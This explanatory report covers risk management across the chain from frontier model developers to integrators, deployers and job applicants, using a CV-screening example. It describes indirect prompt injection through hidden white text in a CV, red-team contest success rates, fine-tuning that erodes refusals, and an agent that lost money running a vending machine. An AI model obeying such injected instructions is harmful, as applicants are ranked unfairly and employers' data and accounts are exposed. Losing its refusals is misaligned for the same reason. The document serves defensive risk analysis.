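# Risk management downstream of frontier AI models: deployment, integration and use by third parties

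## Who is downstream of a frontier AI model, and what does managing risk mean there?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can write software, summarise a contract or compare a CV with a job description. Almost everyone uses these models through applications, which are products or services that companies build around a model with their own instructions, data, tools, interface and checks. Everything that happens to a model after its developer makes it available is downstream of that developer, including integration into products, modification, deployment in organisations and everyday use. Downstream risk management is the attempt to find, assess and reduce the harm that can arise at those stages.

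The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also separates the model from the application. Its definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, describe a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can integrate into many different systems. An AI system is what people use, and it generates predictions, content, recommendations or decisions from the input it receives.

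### From the developer to the applicant

A hypothetical software company sells a CV-screening product to employers. A separate model developer trained the model that reads the CVs, using rented or purchased computing power and a very large amount of data, and then offered it to other businesses through its own website and a cloud platform. The software company opened an account with the cloud platform and built its product around the model, which makes it the integrator.

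An employer licenses the product and so becomes the deployer. One of its recruiters uploads a job description and 300 CVs. The product sends each CV to the model, collects a score and a short explanation, and shows the recruiter a ranked list. The recruiter reads the top 20 or so and invites some of those applicants to an interview. The applicants are at the far end of the chain. They have no contract with the software company, the cloud platform or the model developer, and they may not know that a model read their CV.

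The European Commission's *Employment* page, which gives examples of how the AI Act classifies workplace tools, describes a product that compares CVs with job descriptions or past hiring data and produces scores, rankings or labels such as "high fit". Recruiters may overrule it, but its ranking is a primary input to their decision. The Commission warns that such a tool could rank candidates lower or exclude them because of their gender or a disability, and classes it as high-risk. Rules for that class apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. A tool that only organises the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it is not classed as high-risk, and neither is an assistant that helps a candidate tailor a CV to a vacancy. All three tools could run on the same frontier model, but they are classified differently because they are used for different tasks.

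*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) estimates that thousands of businesses and individuals in the middle of the chain modify other people's models. As a sign of growth, it cites Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, a cloud platform for OpenAI's models, which grew from over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 late that year. The Azure figures are three years old and count customers of only one platform, some of which presumably never modified a model.

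One company can also hold several positions at once. Williams and colleagues point out that OpenAI trains the GPT models and runs a store where others distribute applications based on them. If the model developer in the example launched its own CV-screening product, it would be both developer and integrator. A large employer with its own programmers might build a screening tool for its recruiters instead of buying one from the software company, which would make it both integrator and deployer.

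### Four ways to obtain a model

How a company gets a model affects how much the company can change. The simplest way is to buy a finished product. An employer might subscribe to a general chat assistant and let its recruiters paste CVs into it, or license the CV-screening product from the example. Either way, somebody else has already made nearly all the design choices.

The software company in the example uses an API, an interface through which its program sends text to the model and receives text back. The model itself stays on the computers of the developer or the cloud platform. Around it the software company adds several layers of its own:

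- The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any CV. It might tell the model to score each applicant from 0 to 100 against the job description and to disregard names, ages and photographs.
- Scaffolding is the software that lets a model use tools, keep records and work through a task of many steps. Here it extracts the text from each file, sends the CVs one by one, looks up unfamiliar qualifications in a database and sorts the scores.
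- A guardrail is a check outside the model that blocks, alters or flags what goes in or comes out. One guardrail might strip photographs from the files before the model receives them. Another might hold back any explanation that mentions pregnancy and send that CV to a person.

A third way is hosted fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a much smaller set of data to change how it behaves. The software company could upload several thousand old CVs together with the decisions that recruiters made on them. The model developer or cloud platform would then run the extra training and host the altered model, so the software company would never hold a copy. Williams and colleagues, drawing on research from 2023, report that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of the original training. It also introduces a risk that the original model may not have had. If the recruiters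 favoured men, the model will learn to favour men from their decisions.

Finally, some developers publish open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights, which are the numerical parameters a model acquires in training, then run the model on their own computers and alter it as they like. Companies that do this can usually make deeper changes than an API allows, and the original developer has less oversight of the result. But Williams and colleagues note that a company with the weights may be better equipped to find and fix the problems its own changes cause than one that fine-tuned through an API.

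### One company, several names

Laws, standards and research papers in this field use the same few words for different companies, so a reader who moves between them can easily misread who is supposed to do what.

The AI Act mainly distinguishes between providers and deployers. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Both the model developer and the software company in the example are therefore providers, one of a model and the other of a system. The Act also uses a narrower term, "downstream provider", for a company whose AI system integrates a model, whether its own or another company's. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a guide for companies, classifies a business as a provider if it builds existing AI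 software into its own product and offers that product, and as a deployer if it licenses a finished tool. The guide treats self-hosting as a borderline case, but on its reading an employer that runs a language model on its own servers for its own staff would generally count as a provider too.

Another EU term, "downstream modifier", refers to someone who changes the model itself. The law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models* that, under Commission guidance of July 2025, some of them become providers of the modified model.

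The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define their own terms in *Information technology* (2022), usually cited as 22989. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, summarises two of the standard's main roles: a producer designs and trains models, and a provider offers AI systems to others as products or services. The software company in the example sells a product, so it looks like a provider. But the consultancy Pivot Point Security (2025) places the standard's "AI system integrator" under a different role, AI partner. The standard's term "AI developer", which *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) quotes, covers any organisation concerned with developing AI services and products, so it fits the software company too. "Deployer" can also mislead, because the EU and ISO use it differently. Advisera's *AI roles according to ISO 42001 and the EU AI Act* matches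 the EU deployer to the ISO customer or user, and places the ISO deployer among the producers.

Researchers add further definitions. For Williams and colleagues, a "downstream developer" is anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a model that another actor developed, and building scaffolding counts as modification. The software company in the example is therefore a downstream developer, while the employer is not, and neither is a company that uses an unmodified model for one specific purpose. The distinction is hard to apply in practice, because the paper includes prompting among its examples of modification and nearly every integrator writes a system prompt. The paper's findings about downstream developers should not be applied to employers and other deployers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines "AI deployer" very broadly.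 The term includes both organisations that put AI into products for customers and those that use AI internally, so it covers the software company and the employer alike.

The table sets these names side by side.

| Actor in the example | EU AI Act | ISO/IEC 22989 | Names in research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | AI producer | Foundation model developer, upstream developer |
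| Cloud platform | No specific term | AI platform provider | Hosting provider, infrastructure provider |
| Integrator (the software company) | Provider of an AI system, downstream provider | AI provider, AI developer or AI system integrator | Downstream developer (if it modifies the model), AI deployer |
| Deployer (the employer) | Deployer | AI customer or AI user | AI deployer, business user |
| Applicant | Affected person | AI subject | Affected stakeholder |

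### What counts as risk

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), the best-known general standard, defines it more broadly as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, and the objectives are those of the organisation applying the standard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety standards use the narrower idea of harm to people.

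The two definitions can lead to different ratings of the same risk in the CV-screening product. If the product gives a well-qualified applicant a low score, the applicant loses a chance at a job, but the employer loses very little, because it has plenty of other good candidates and will probably never learn of the mistake. An employer that looked only at its own objectives could rate this risk as minor, so the harm-based definition is more useful here.

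Risk managers also distinguish inherent risk, the level before any safeguards, from residual risk, the level that remains once safeguards are in place. Suppose 200 qualified people apply to an employer, and the product wrongly ranks 20 of them below the cut-off for an interview. The inherent likelihood that a qualified applicant loses an interview to an error is then 10%. If a recruiter rereads some of the rejected CVs and reinstates 12 of the 20, eight qualified applicants are still wrongly rejected, and the residual likelihood is 4%.

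Whether an average of 4% is acceptable depends on who the eight are, because one group may bear most of the harm. If 40 of the 200 qualified applicants have a gap in their employment history because of illness or disability, and six of the eight come from this group, its wrongful rejection rate is 15% (6 of 40), compared with 1.25% (2 of 160) for the other qualified applicants.

### The steps of managing it

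ISO 31000 gives guidance on a process that organisations in any industry can follow, but ISO does not allow its use for certification. Ziosi and colleagues use the same sequence of steps for frontier AI. In the example, the steps would run roughly as follows.

1. Scope and criteria: the software company writes down what the product is for (shortlisting for office jobs, say, with a recruiter making the final choice) and how much error it will accept, including the largest gap it will tolerate between groups of equally qualified applicants.
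2. Identification: it lists what could go wrong, such as low scores for people with career gaps, misread foreign qualifications, or an applicant who hides text in a CV that the model mistakes for an instruction.
3. Analysis: it estimates how likely each of these is and how badly it would hurt applicants, for instance by running matched pairs of CVs that differ only in a career gap.
4. Evaluation: it compares the estimates with the criteria from the first step and decides which risks need action before any employer uses the product.
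5. Treatment: it changes the system prompt, adds a guardrail, requires a human to review certain rejections or drops a feature, and then measures what risk remains.

Consultation, monitoring and record-keeping go on alongside all five, and the process repeats as new information comes in. The standard calls measures that change a risk "controls" and notes that they may not have the intended effect. For example, having a recruiter review rejections may not work as intended if the recruiter has 280 to get through before lunch.

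Setting the criteria first makes it harder to fit them to the results. Older industries have fixed numerical criteria. Ziosi and colleagues report that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The software company could set the same kind of limit for wrongful rejections, although a lost interview is harder to define and count than a crash.

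In ISO 31000, "treatment" covers accepting a risk or transferring it to somebody else, as well as reducing harm. Ziosi and colleagues prefer the word "mitigation" because accepting or transferring a risk doesn't make anyone safer. If the employer's contract obliges the software company to pay for any discrimination claim, the employer has treated its own risk, but the applicant is just as likely to be turned away as before.

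The process also assumes that an organisation can say where its responsibility begins and ends. In the example, at least four companies contribute to every score. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, propose that each organisation should take on the tasks for which it has enough information or ability to act usefully, or substantially more of either than the others in the chain. Under that rule, the model developer would test the model's general behaviour, the software company would test the scoring, and the employer would monitor how its recruiters use the ranking.

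That is sensible, but it requires each company to know what the others have covered. Ziosi and colleagues find no standardised way to list the components an AI product depends on or to decide who is responsible for the points where they connect, and they warn that risks at those points may be overlooked. The software company may assume the model developer has already checked for bias against disabled applicants. The model developer, which has never seen the scoring instructions, may leave that check to the software company, and the employer may assume one of them has done it.

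## What can each actor control, and what can it see?

One way to keep tasks from being missed is to work out what each company can do. In the CV-screening example, the software company can rewrite the scoring instructions in an afternoon but cannot retrain the model. The employer can do neither, but it is the only one that learns whether the people it interviewed suited the job.

Cloud companies have long published "shared responsibility" documents that divide security work between themselves and their customers, and some of these now cover AI. Microsoft distinguishes the platform that runs the model, the application, and the way people use it, and generally places responsibility with whoever performs the task. For a finished product such as Copilot, its AI assistant, Microsoft takes operational responsibility for everything from the model to the safety systems. When a customer builds on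 its platform, Microsoft and the customer share responsibility for model design, tuning and integration. Microsoft recommends that companies start with finished products because these require the least expertise. Microsoft sells such products, so it benefits from this advice, and an employer that follows it gives up control as well as work.

### From the model's training to the recruiter's decision

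The *AI Security Scoping Matrix* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, ranks uses of AI by how much of the model and its data the customer owns. The employer belongs to the second of its five scopes, for companies that buy a business application with AI features. The software company belongs to the third, for companies that build their own application on somebody else's model. Neither can change the training or the weights, and both see the effects of training only in the model's output. If the software company suspects that the model undervalues foreign degrees, it can test for that, but it cannot check which training documents led to it.

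The developer also controls the model's refusals. It trains the model to turn down certain requests and may run classifiers, smaller models that sort text into categories, on incoming traffic. Forrester's analyst report *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out that customers do not administer the safeguards on these two Claude models. Their developer, Anthropic, sets the scope and sensitivity. In the example, the CV of a virologist or a computer-security tester might trigger such a safeguard. The software company would notice that a score was missing. The developer would have a record of a blocked request about pathogens or malware, but might never learn that an applicant had lost an interview because of it.

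Cloud platforms add their own filters. Microsoft's standard filters block violent, hateful, sexual and self-harm content that they rate as medium or high severity. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, every customer can change those thresholds. Turning the filters off requires approval, and only customers managed by a Microsoft account team or enrolled in an eligible programme can apply. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* describes fixed filters for child sexual abuse material and copied text, plus adjustable filters that check the model's output but not its input. None of these filters would catch an unfair ranking, because a score of 41 out of 100 contains no hateful or violent words.

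A more relevant filter detects prompt injection, which is text in a document or web page that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. Microsoft's documentation for its older portal lists the filter for injection through documents as off by default. To use it, the software company has to turn it on and format each CV in the request so that the filter recognises it as a document. Google Cloud recommends its default settings only where a company expects no malicious input. CVs come from strangers who want a high score, so the software company would need more than the defaults on either platform.

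The software company writes the system prompt. The employer supplies the job description and may never see the rest of the prompt. Google Cloud warns that a model may still fail to follow its system instructions, and the software company can detect this only by testing the scores.

Control over connected data is more evenly divided. The employer decides which records to connect, and the software company's code selects what goes into each request. AWS explains that a model does not enforce access control over the data it receives. If the product adds confidential notes about former employees to a request, the model may repeat them to any recruiter, so it is safer to leave them out. Tools need a similar division of work. For example, the software company builds the link to the employer's calendar, and the employer grants permission to use it.

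Human approval also depends on both companies. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI, an open project of the standards body OASIS, divides responsibility for overriding AI agents. Under the framework, the application's developer builds the means to intervene, while the organisation that uses the application sets the rules, trains its staff and answers for the result. The software company might have a log showing that a recruiter opened a rejected CV for four seconds, but only the employer can find out whether the recruiter had time to do more.

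Each company also chooses who gets access. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models* policy, only approved partners can use the Mythos models. The software company picks its customers, and the employer decides which recruiters get an account.

Logging determines who can notice patterns in how a model is used. On Bedrock, Amazon's platform for models from several developers, AWS gives those developers no access to customers' prompts or outputs. Customers choose whether AWS itself may store them, within limits that depend on the model. According to AWS's *Data retention* page, Claude Opus 4.8 runs without storage, while customers of Claude Fable 5.2 must accept storage and possible human review by AWS unless they have an exemption. AWS keeps the material for up to 30 days and does not pass it to Anthropic. An earlier version of the page made access to certain models conditional on sharing data with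 the developer, so a company that checked then who could read its applicants' CVs would need to check again.

Anthropic requires logs to be stored for its most capable models because some misuse can be detected only across many requests. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this difficult, and the company has since begun to offer an alternative, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, that lets a customer keep the logs in its own cloud account. Anthropic's automated systems search these logs for signs of serious misuse, such as cyberattacks or stolen credentials, and send any warnings to the customer. OpenAI had announced a system with a similar purpose a month earlier, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

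Neither company says these systems check for unfair rankings. Bias, like misuse, is hard to detect from a single low score but might be clear across several thousand. The records that could show it are the software company's log of scores and the employer's log of whom it interviewed and hired.

Every company in the chain can stop some use of the model. The developer can withdraw a version of the model, which affects all its customers at once, and the platform can close an account. The software company can switch off scoring and leave recruiters with a plain searchable list. The employer can go back to reading the CVs itself. The companies that can stop the most use are the least likely to learn of a reason to do so. AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* makes AWS responsible for incidents in the Bedrock service and customers responsible for those on their own side. Under this division,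 AWS has no incident to respond to if the product rejects the wrong people while Bedrock itself is working properly.

### What fine-tuning and open weights change

The table shows these controls for the software company's current arrangement, which is API access through a cloud platform, and for two alternatives. In the last column, the software company runs an open-weight model on its own computers. A dash means a company normally has no part in the control.

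| Control | Model developer | Cloud platform | Software company | Employer | Change with hosted fine-tuning | Change with open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and weights | Sets them | Hosts the model | Sees outputs only | Sees outputs only | Software company adds training data | Software company can inspect and alter weights |
| Built-in refusals | Sets them | – | Sees refusals | Sees missing scores | Extra training may weaken them | Software company can remove them |
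| Platform filters | – | Sets limits and defaults | Adjusts them, sees blocks | Sees missing scores | Little change | Software company supplies its own |
| Fine-tuning | May offer it | May offer it | Not used | – | Software company picks data, host runs training | Software company does all of it |
| System prompt | – | – | Writes it, tests its effect | Sees the scores | No change | No change |
| Connected data | – | Processes it | Selects what the model receives | Supplies it | Old CVs also enter training | Data can stay with software company |
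| Tools and permissions | – | May check tool use | Builds the links | Grants access | No change | Platform checks disappear |
| Human approval | – | – | Builds the review step | Sets rules, sees practice | No change | No change |
| Choice of users | Can exclude businesses | Approves accounts | Picks employers | Picks recruiters | No change | Anyone can download the model |
| Logging | Depends on terms | Offers settings, may store requests | Records scores | Records interviews and hires | Host also handles training files | Developer and platform receive nothing |
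| Power to stop | Withdraws model or access | Blocks account | Switches off product | Stops using it | Host can withdraw altered model | Developer cannot recall copies |

Hosted fine-tuning lets the software company choose which old CVs and hiring decisions to train the model on, but the company still cannot inspect the resulting weights. It may also have to delete some of this data later. AWS notes that the only fully effective way to remove data from a model is to delete it from the training set and train a new version. That is expensive if a single former applicant invokes the right to erasure under EU data protection law.

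Barrett and colleagues advise companies that substantially extend a model to consider taking on the model developer's testing and documentation tasks, because fine-tuned versions often have capabilities that the original lacks. CoSAI instead makes the application's developer responsible for the work of fine-tuning and the model's developer accountable for it. This division is hard to defend in the CV example, where the model developer cannot judge whether the recruiters' past decisions were fair.

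With open weights, the software company could inspect the whole model, but this would be of limited use because nobody can read a bias against career gaps directly from billions of numbers. Barrett and colleagues point out that the original developer cannot shut down or decommission systems that others build from downloaded weights, and that the same is true if the weights leak.

### The gap in knowledge runs both ways

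The model developer does not know the setting in which the model is used, and the deployer cannot inspect the model. For example, if the average score of job applicants with career gaps falls by six points after the developer releases a new version, the deployer cannot examine the model to find the cause.

The developer knows what it changed in training, but it has never seen a score. The cloud platform sees normal error rates and response times. The software company can detect the fall in scores if it records career gaps and checks for a change, but it cannot tell whether the old or new scores were more accurate. The employer may not know that the model changed. It will eventually find out how good the applicants were, but only those the product ranked high enough to interview. To learn whether the low scores were wrong, it would have to interview some applicants from the bottom of the list.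 The explanation beside each score is of limited help because it comes from the same model and may not reflect how the model produced the score.

The developer cannot close its half of the gap just by trying to anticipate possible uses. Ziosi and colleagues describe the frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for frontier systems, whose capabilities depend on context, prompting, tools and interactions with other systems. The developer could ask for more of its customers' data, but some of that data is deliberately withheld. Banks, law firms, hospitals and job applicants have good reasons to keep their records from a model developer. In the example, the software company could send the developer a summary of how scores differed before and after the update, without the CVs. The developer could in turn announce updates in advance and describe what it changed.

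### Testing the Berkeley principle

In their risk-management profile from the University of California, Berkeley, Barrett and colleagues propose a principle for assigning tasks under these conditions. It assigns a task to any company that knows enough or can do enough to act usefully, or clearly more than the rest of the chain, and to any company that could acquire that ability. For example, a software company that has never tested for bias would still be responsible for doing so if it could hire someone who knows how.

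The principle works well when one company has nearly everything a task requires. Tests for dangerous capabilities need direct access to the model, so Barrett and colleagues assign these tests to the developer. They ask downstream companies to define the context of use, which in the example means deciding which jobs the product covers and who counts as qualified. They also ask these companies to report critical flaws in the model to its developer, because other customers may have the same problem.

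Responsibility for bias against applicants with career gaps is harder to assign. The software company can measure score differences and change the prompt. The developer can reduce the bias in training for every customer at once, and the employer can find out whether the rejected applicants were qualified. Because the principle links its conditions with "or", each of the three meets enough of them to take some constructive action, and so each is responsible. This is safer than having no one responsible, but it does not settle who must act if the other two wait.

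CoSAI starts from the opposite rule, that every component should have exactly one accountable party. It works through a prompt injection that gets past a customer chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data:

- The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting known weaknesses.
- The cloud platform is accountable for isolating customers from one another, which limits the damage.
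- The application's developer is accountable for guardrails, input checks and limits on what data the chatbot can reach.
- The organisation that deployed the chatbot is accountable for classifying its data, deciding what the chatbot may access and having a plan for incidents.

This is better than four companies blaming one another, but the employer's risk still depends on how the components work together. Suppose 50 of its 5,000 applicants hide instructions in their CVs. The model follows 10% of such instructions, and the software company's guardrail catches 80% of them. If the two rates are independent, one applicant gets an undeserved high score (50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1). If the wording that works on the model also tends to get past the guardrail, as many as five do. The developer could estimate the first rate and the software company the second, but neither would discover the overlap by testing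 only its own part.

Neither rule names a company to run the combined test. The software company is the natural choice because it can send CVs through the whole product, but it would need examples of attacks from the developer and realistic CVs from the employer. Under a workable version of the Berkeley principle, the companies would first list everyone who holds part of what a task needs, then name one of them in a contract as the lead. Barrett and colleagues already expect developers to give downstream companies the necessary information and those companies to request more, though their profile is voluntary.

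### When the application can act

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and takes actions with limited supervision. Suppose the software company turns its product into an agent that opens applicants' online portfolios, sends their qualifications to an outside verification service, and books interviews or sends rejections from the employer's email account. The verification service has a contract with the software company but not with the model developer. The firm that hosts an applicant's portfolio has no contract with any company in the chain. Text from both still reaches the model and could carry hidden instructions.

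Checks at these new points of contact are less mature. Microsoft offers guardrails at four points: the user's input, the agent's request to a tool, the tool's response and the final output. The two tool guardrails work only for agents and are still in preview. Microsoft can also scan tool responses for hidden instructions if the customer enables it.

CoSAI shifts accountability as agents become more autonomous. When a person starts every action, the organisation using the agent keeps primary accountability. When the agent carries out approved plans or works within guardrails under supervision, accountability shifts to the application's developer. At the highest levels of autonomy, the company that supplies the agent platform shares accountability, which is hard to reconcile with the rule of one accountable party. CoSAI suggests that organisations require contract clauses from that supplier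 for the most autonomous agents, but such clauses would not bind the firm hosting the applicant's portfolio.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that agents widen the existing information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers, and that disclosure duties do not adequately solve the problem of responsibility spread across many parties. Some of the Berkeley researchers produced a separate profile for agents in February 2026. They consider model-centred approaches inadequate for the risks of agents, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026).

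Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment that shows how much an AI agent's performance can depend on its setting. Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, which lost money. A later version, with improved models and better oversight tools, did substantially better in Anthropic's own offices. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Two offices are a small sample, but a developer that had tested the agent only on its own staff would have had little warning of these failures.

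The employer does have one strong control over an agent, which is to revoke its access to the company mailbox. This requires no knowledge of the model. CoSAI's sample rules call for halting an agent within ten seconds of a safety violation. Someone has to notice the violation first, so CoSAI also asks for a log of every tool call, human override and attempt to cross a boundary. Even a quick halt cannot recall rejection emails the agent has already sent.

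## Why does a model's safety assessment not settle the risk of an application built on it?

Before the software company chooses a model for its CV-screening product, it can read the safety tests that developers publish. Most check whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network, or how reliably it refuses harmful requests. Developers do most of this model-level assessment before any customer has written a system prompt.

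Safety engineers in older industries assess a system in its context of use, as McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. For a self-driving car, that context includes the road layout, the speed limits and the weather. Safety work on frontier models concentrates on matters that do not depend on any particular use, such as whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. Safety standards also start from a system's intended use, as Ziosi and colleagues note, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use. In the example, the context of use includes the employer's job description, its cut-off for interviews and the number of CVs its recruiters have to read, none of which the model developer has tested.

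### Capability that the application adds

An application can be more capable than the model its developer tested. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that do not come from a better base model. They describe three kinds:

- Inference gain comes from spending more computing power each time the model answers, for example by letting it reason for longer or by combining many attempts. With one such technique, a small open-weight model from the Qwen family performed on a par with o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes.
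- Systems gain comes from what a company builds around the model or trains into it for a narrow task, such as tools, elaborate prompts and teams of agents. Google's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger. It became the first language-model agent to discover a zero-day, a software flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.
- Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer and testers cannot get, such as classified records of software flaws, government expertise or specialised hardware. Because access is restricted, nobody outside can easily estimate how large the gain is.

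These gains can add up. An agent that looks for security flaws might use tools to recognise them and extra computing power to try many ways of exploiting them. Systems gains also cost little compared with training a model, and anyone can copy a good scaffold once somebody publishes it. Goemans and colleagues cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in autumn 2025.

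A developer can test a model with likely scaffolds before release, but not with all possible ones. Some developers therefore now estimate what someone with given resources could get the model to do in a given time, rather than the most it could ever do.

One objection is that the base model still limits what an application can do. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the best-known demonstrations of systems gain, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. They answer that more people can reach dangerous capabilities as the general level rises, even if the highest level still depends on the base model. That seems right for hacking, where a moderately skilled attacker with a good scaffold can do real damage. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, and a model developer has something to gain from the view that rules should extend beyond model developers,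 although the paper proposes such rules as a complement to rules on models.

The paper also concedes that most AI systems do not meaningfully advance the frontier, and that standard tools and prompts leave the base model's safety case largely unchanged. The CV-screening product surely belongs in that group, because nobody would expect its scoring prompt and file reader to help anyone build a weapon.

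But an application can harm people even when it uses only ordinary capabilities. Suppose the software company gives the model a web search tool so that it can check qualifications. The model can also find an applicant's wedding photographs, or an old post about an illness, and these can influence the score. A test for dangerous capabilities would be unlikely to flag this, because finding a web page is not dangerous in itself.

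### Fewer refusals after fine-tuning

A developer measures refusals in the model it releases, but further training can weaken them. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qi and colleagues showed this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chat model. Both models gave more harmful responses on average after training on ordinary, harmless collections of instructions and answers.

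Fraser and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada then measured how stable the effect is. They trained two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on each of two sets of about 14,600 harmless questions and answers. They ran every combination five times, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. They then gave each version of each model 440 unsafe requests and used another model to judge how often each version complied.

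Fine-tuning substantially increased harmful compliance in every case, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme example, Llama models trained on the same data with the same settings complied with between 73% and 82% of the unsafe requests depending only on the random seed, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. A company that fine-tunes once and tests once cannot know whether its result is better than usual.

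The researchers also had Llama answer the training questions and trained it on its own answers. Harmful compliance rose much less, so the damage seems to come mainly from material that is new to the model, and less from the training process. This is a concern for the software company, because several thousand recruiters' decisions would be entirely new to the model.

*RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a method for protecting refusals during fine-tuning, provides further evidence. In its tests, standard fine-tuning on school mathematics problems substantially weakened safety in two open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data did. The proposed method preserved much more of the models' safety than standard fine-tuning on the same problems.

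Training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety, and how much depends heavily on the data. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that harmless datasets from earlier studies weakened their models' safety only modestly, while datasets they built to weaken it had a far larger effect. In one comparison, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of examples that contained the same harmless answers. The model then answered 5% of harmful requests without refusing after training on one set, and 69% after training on the other. They trained only one model on each set, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Checking the training files only for harmful content would not predict this difference.

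All these except GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older closed model from OpenAI, are small open-weight models with one to eight billion parameters. Their figures should not be applied directly to a frontier model that a developer fine-tunes on its own computers. Fraser and colleagues also ran a few tests on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, but found the results hard to compare with the rest because users see and control so little of the process.

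Suppose a recruiter asks the CV-screening product to word a rejection so that it hides the real reason, the applicant's pregnancy. The original model may well refuse. After fine-tuning on old hiring decisions, it may comply, and the developer's published refusal rate would not reflect the change because it describes the original model. Williams and colleagues stress that downstream companies can weaken safety features without meaning to. A company that did so would have no reason to check whether the model still refuses such requests.

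### Instructions hidden in a CV

An application also gives the model text from people its developer did not anticipate. For example, a job applicant could add a line of white text on a white background to their CV, telling the model to give the CV a top score. The recruiter would not see the line, but the software that extracts the text ignores colour and would pass it to the model. This is an indirect prompt injection, because the instruction arrives in material the model is processing, whereas in a direct attack the user types it.

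*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes the public contest that produced the largest body of evidence on such attacks. Gray Swan AI ran the contest in March and April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute and several leading developers as sponsors. Almost 2,000 participants attacked AI agents running on 22 frontier models. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios in areas such as finance, healthcare and customer support, each with simulated tools, rules for the agent to follow and a clear definition of a successful attack.

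Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 succeeded, or roughly one in 29. Every model broke its rules repeatedly. Measured as a share of user sessions, the success rate was almost five times as high for indirect attacks as for direct ones.

| What the attack achieved | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Produced prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
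| Took a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All attacks | 5.7% | 27.1% |

A test in which people only chat with a model would therefore have greatly understated the risk of an agent that reads outside documents.

The organisers then compiled 4,700 of the best attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not taken part in the contest. With one attempt each, the attacks produced a violation in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the figure approached 100% for most models. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack.

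These results come from paid experts who got immediate feedback and could try again, whereas an applicant usually sends one CV and never learns the score. But many attacks worked on several models, and some worked on several tasks with small changes, so an applicant could copy a line that someone else had perfected. Developers have since replaced the models in the contest, so the rates may not hold for current models.

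*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports on a ten-day contest in September 2025 in which 217 active players attempted 11 challenges. About 98% solved the introductory task, and simple guardrails stopped almost nobody. Only about 34% solved the final scenario, which had defences in several steps. A third is still a lot, but the difference shows how much an application's security depends on the defences around the model.

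The design of the product also limits what a successful attack can achieve. The CV-screening product sends each CV to the model separately, so an injected instruction has no other applicant's details to leak. If the product can only score CVs, the instruction can distort the ranking and the explanation but cannot make it send an email. Once the software company turns the product into an agent with access to the employer's mailbox, the relevant figure in the table becomes the 36.8% for prohibited actions, even if the model is unchanged.

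### The same output in two settings

Sometimes nothing is wrong with the model or its output, and the harm comes from what somebody does with it. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), the best-known statement of this view, argues that, with a few exceptions, questions about safety are meaningless unless they specify a context.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or file. The email itself may say only that a project deadline is close and that the details are attached, as thousands of honest emails do. The harmful part is the attachment, which the criminal never shows to the model. A model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write ordinary emails too. They conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be elsewhere, such as in email scanners and lists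 of dangerous links.

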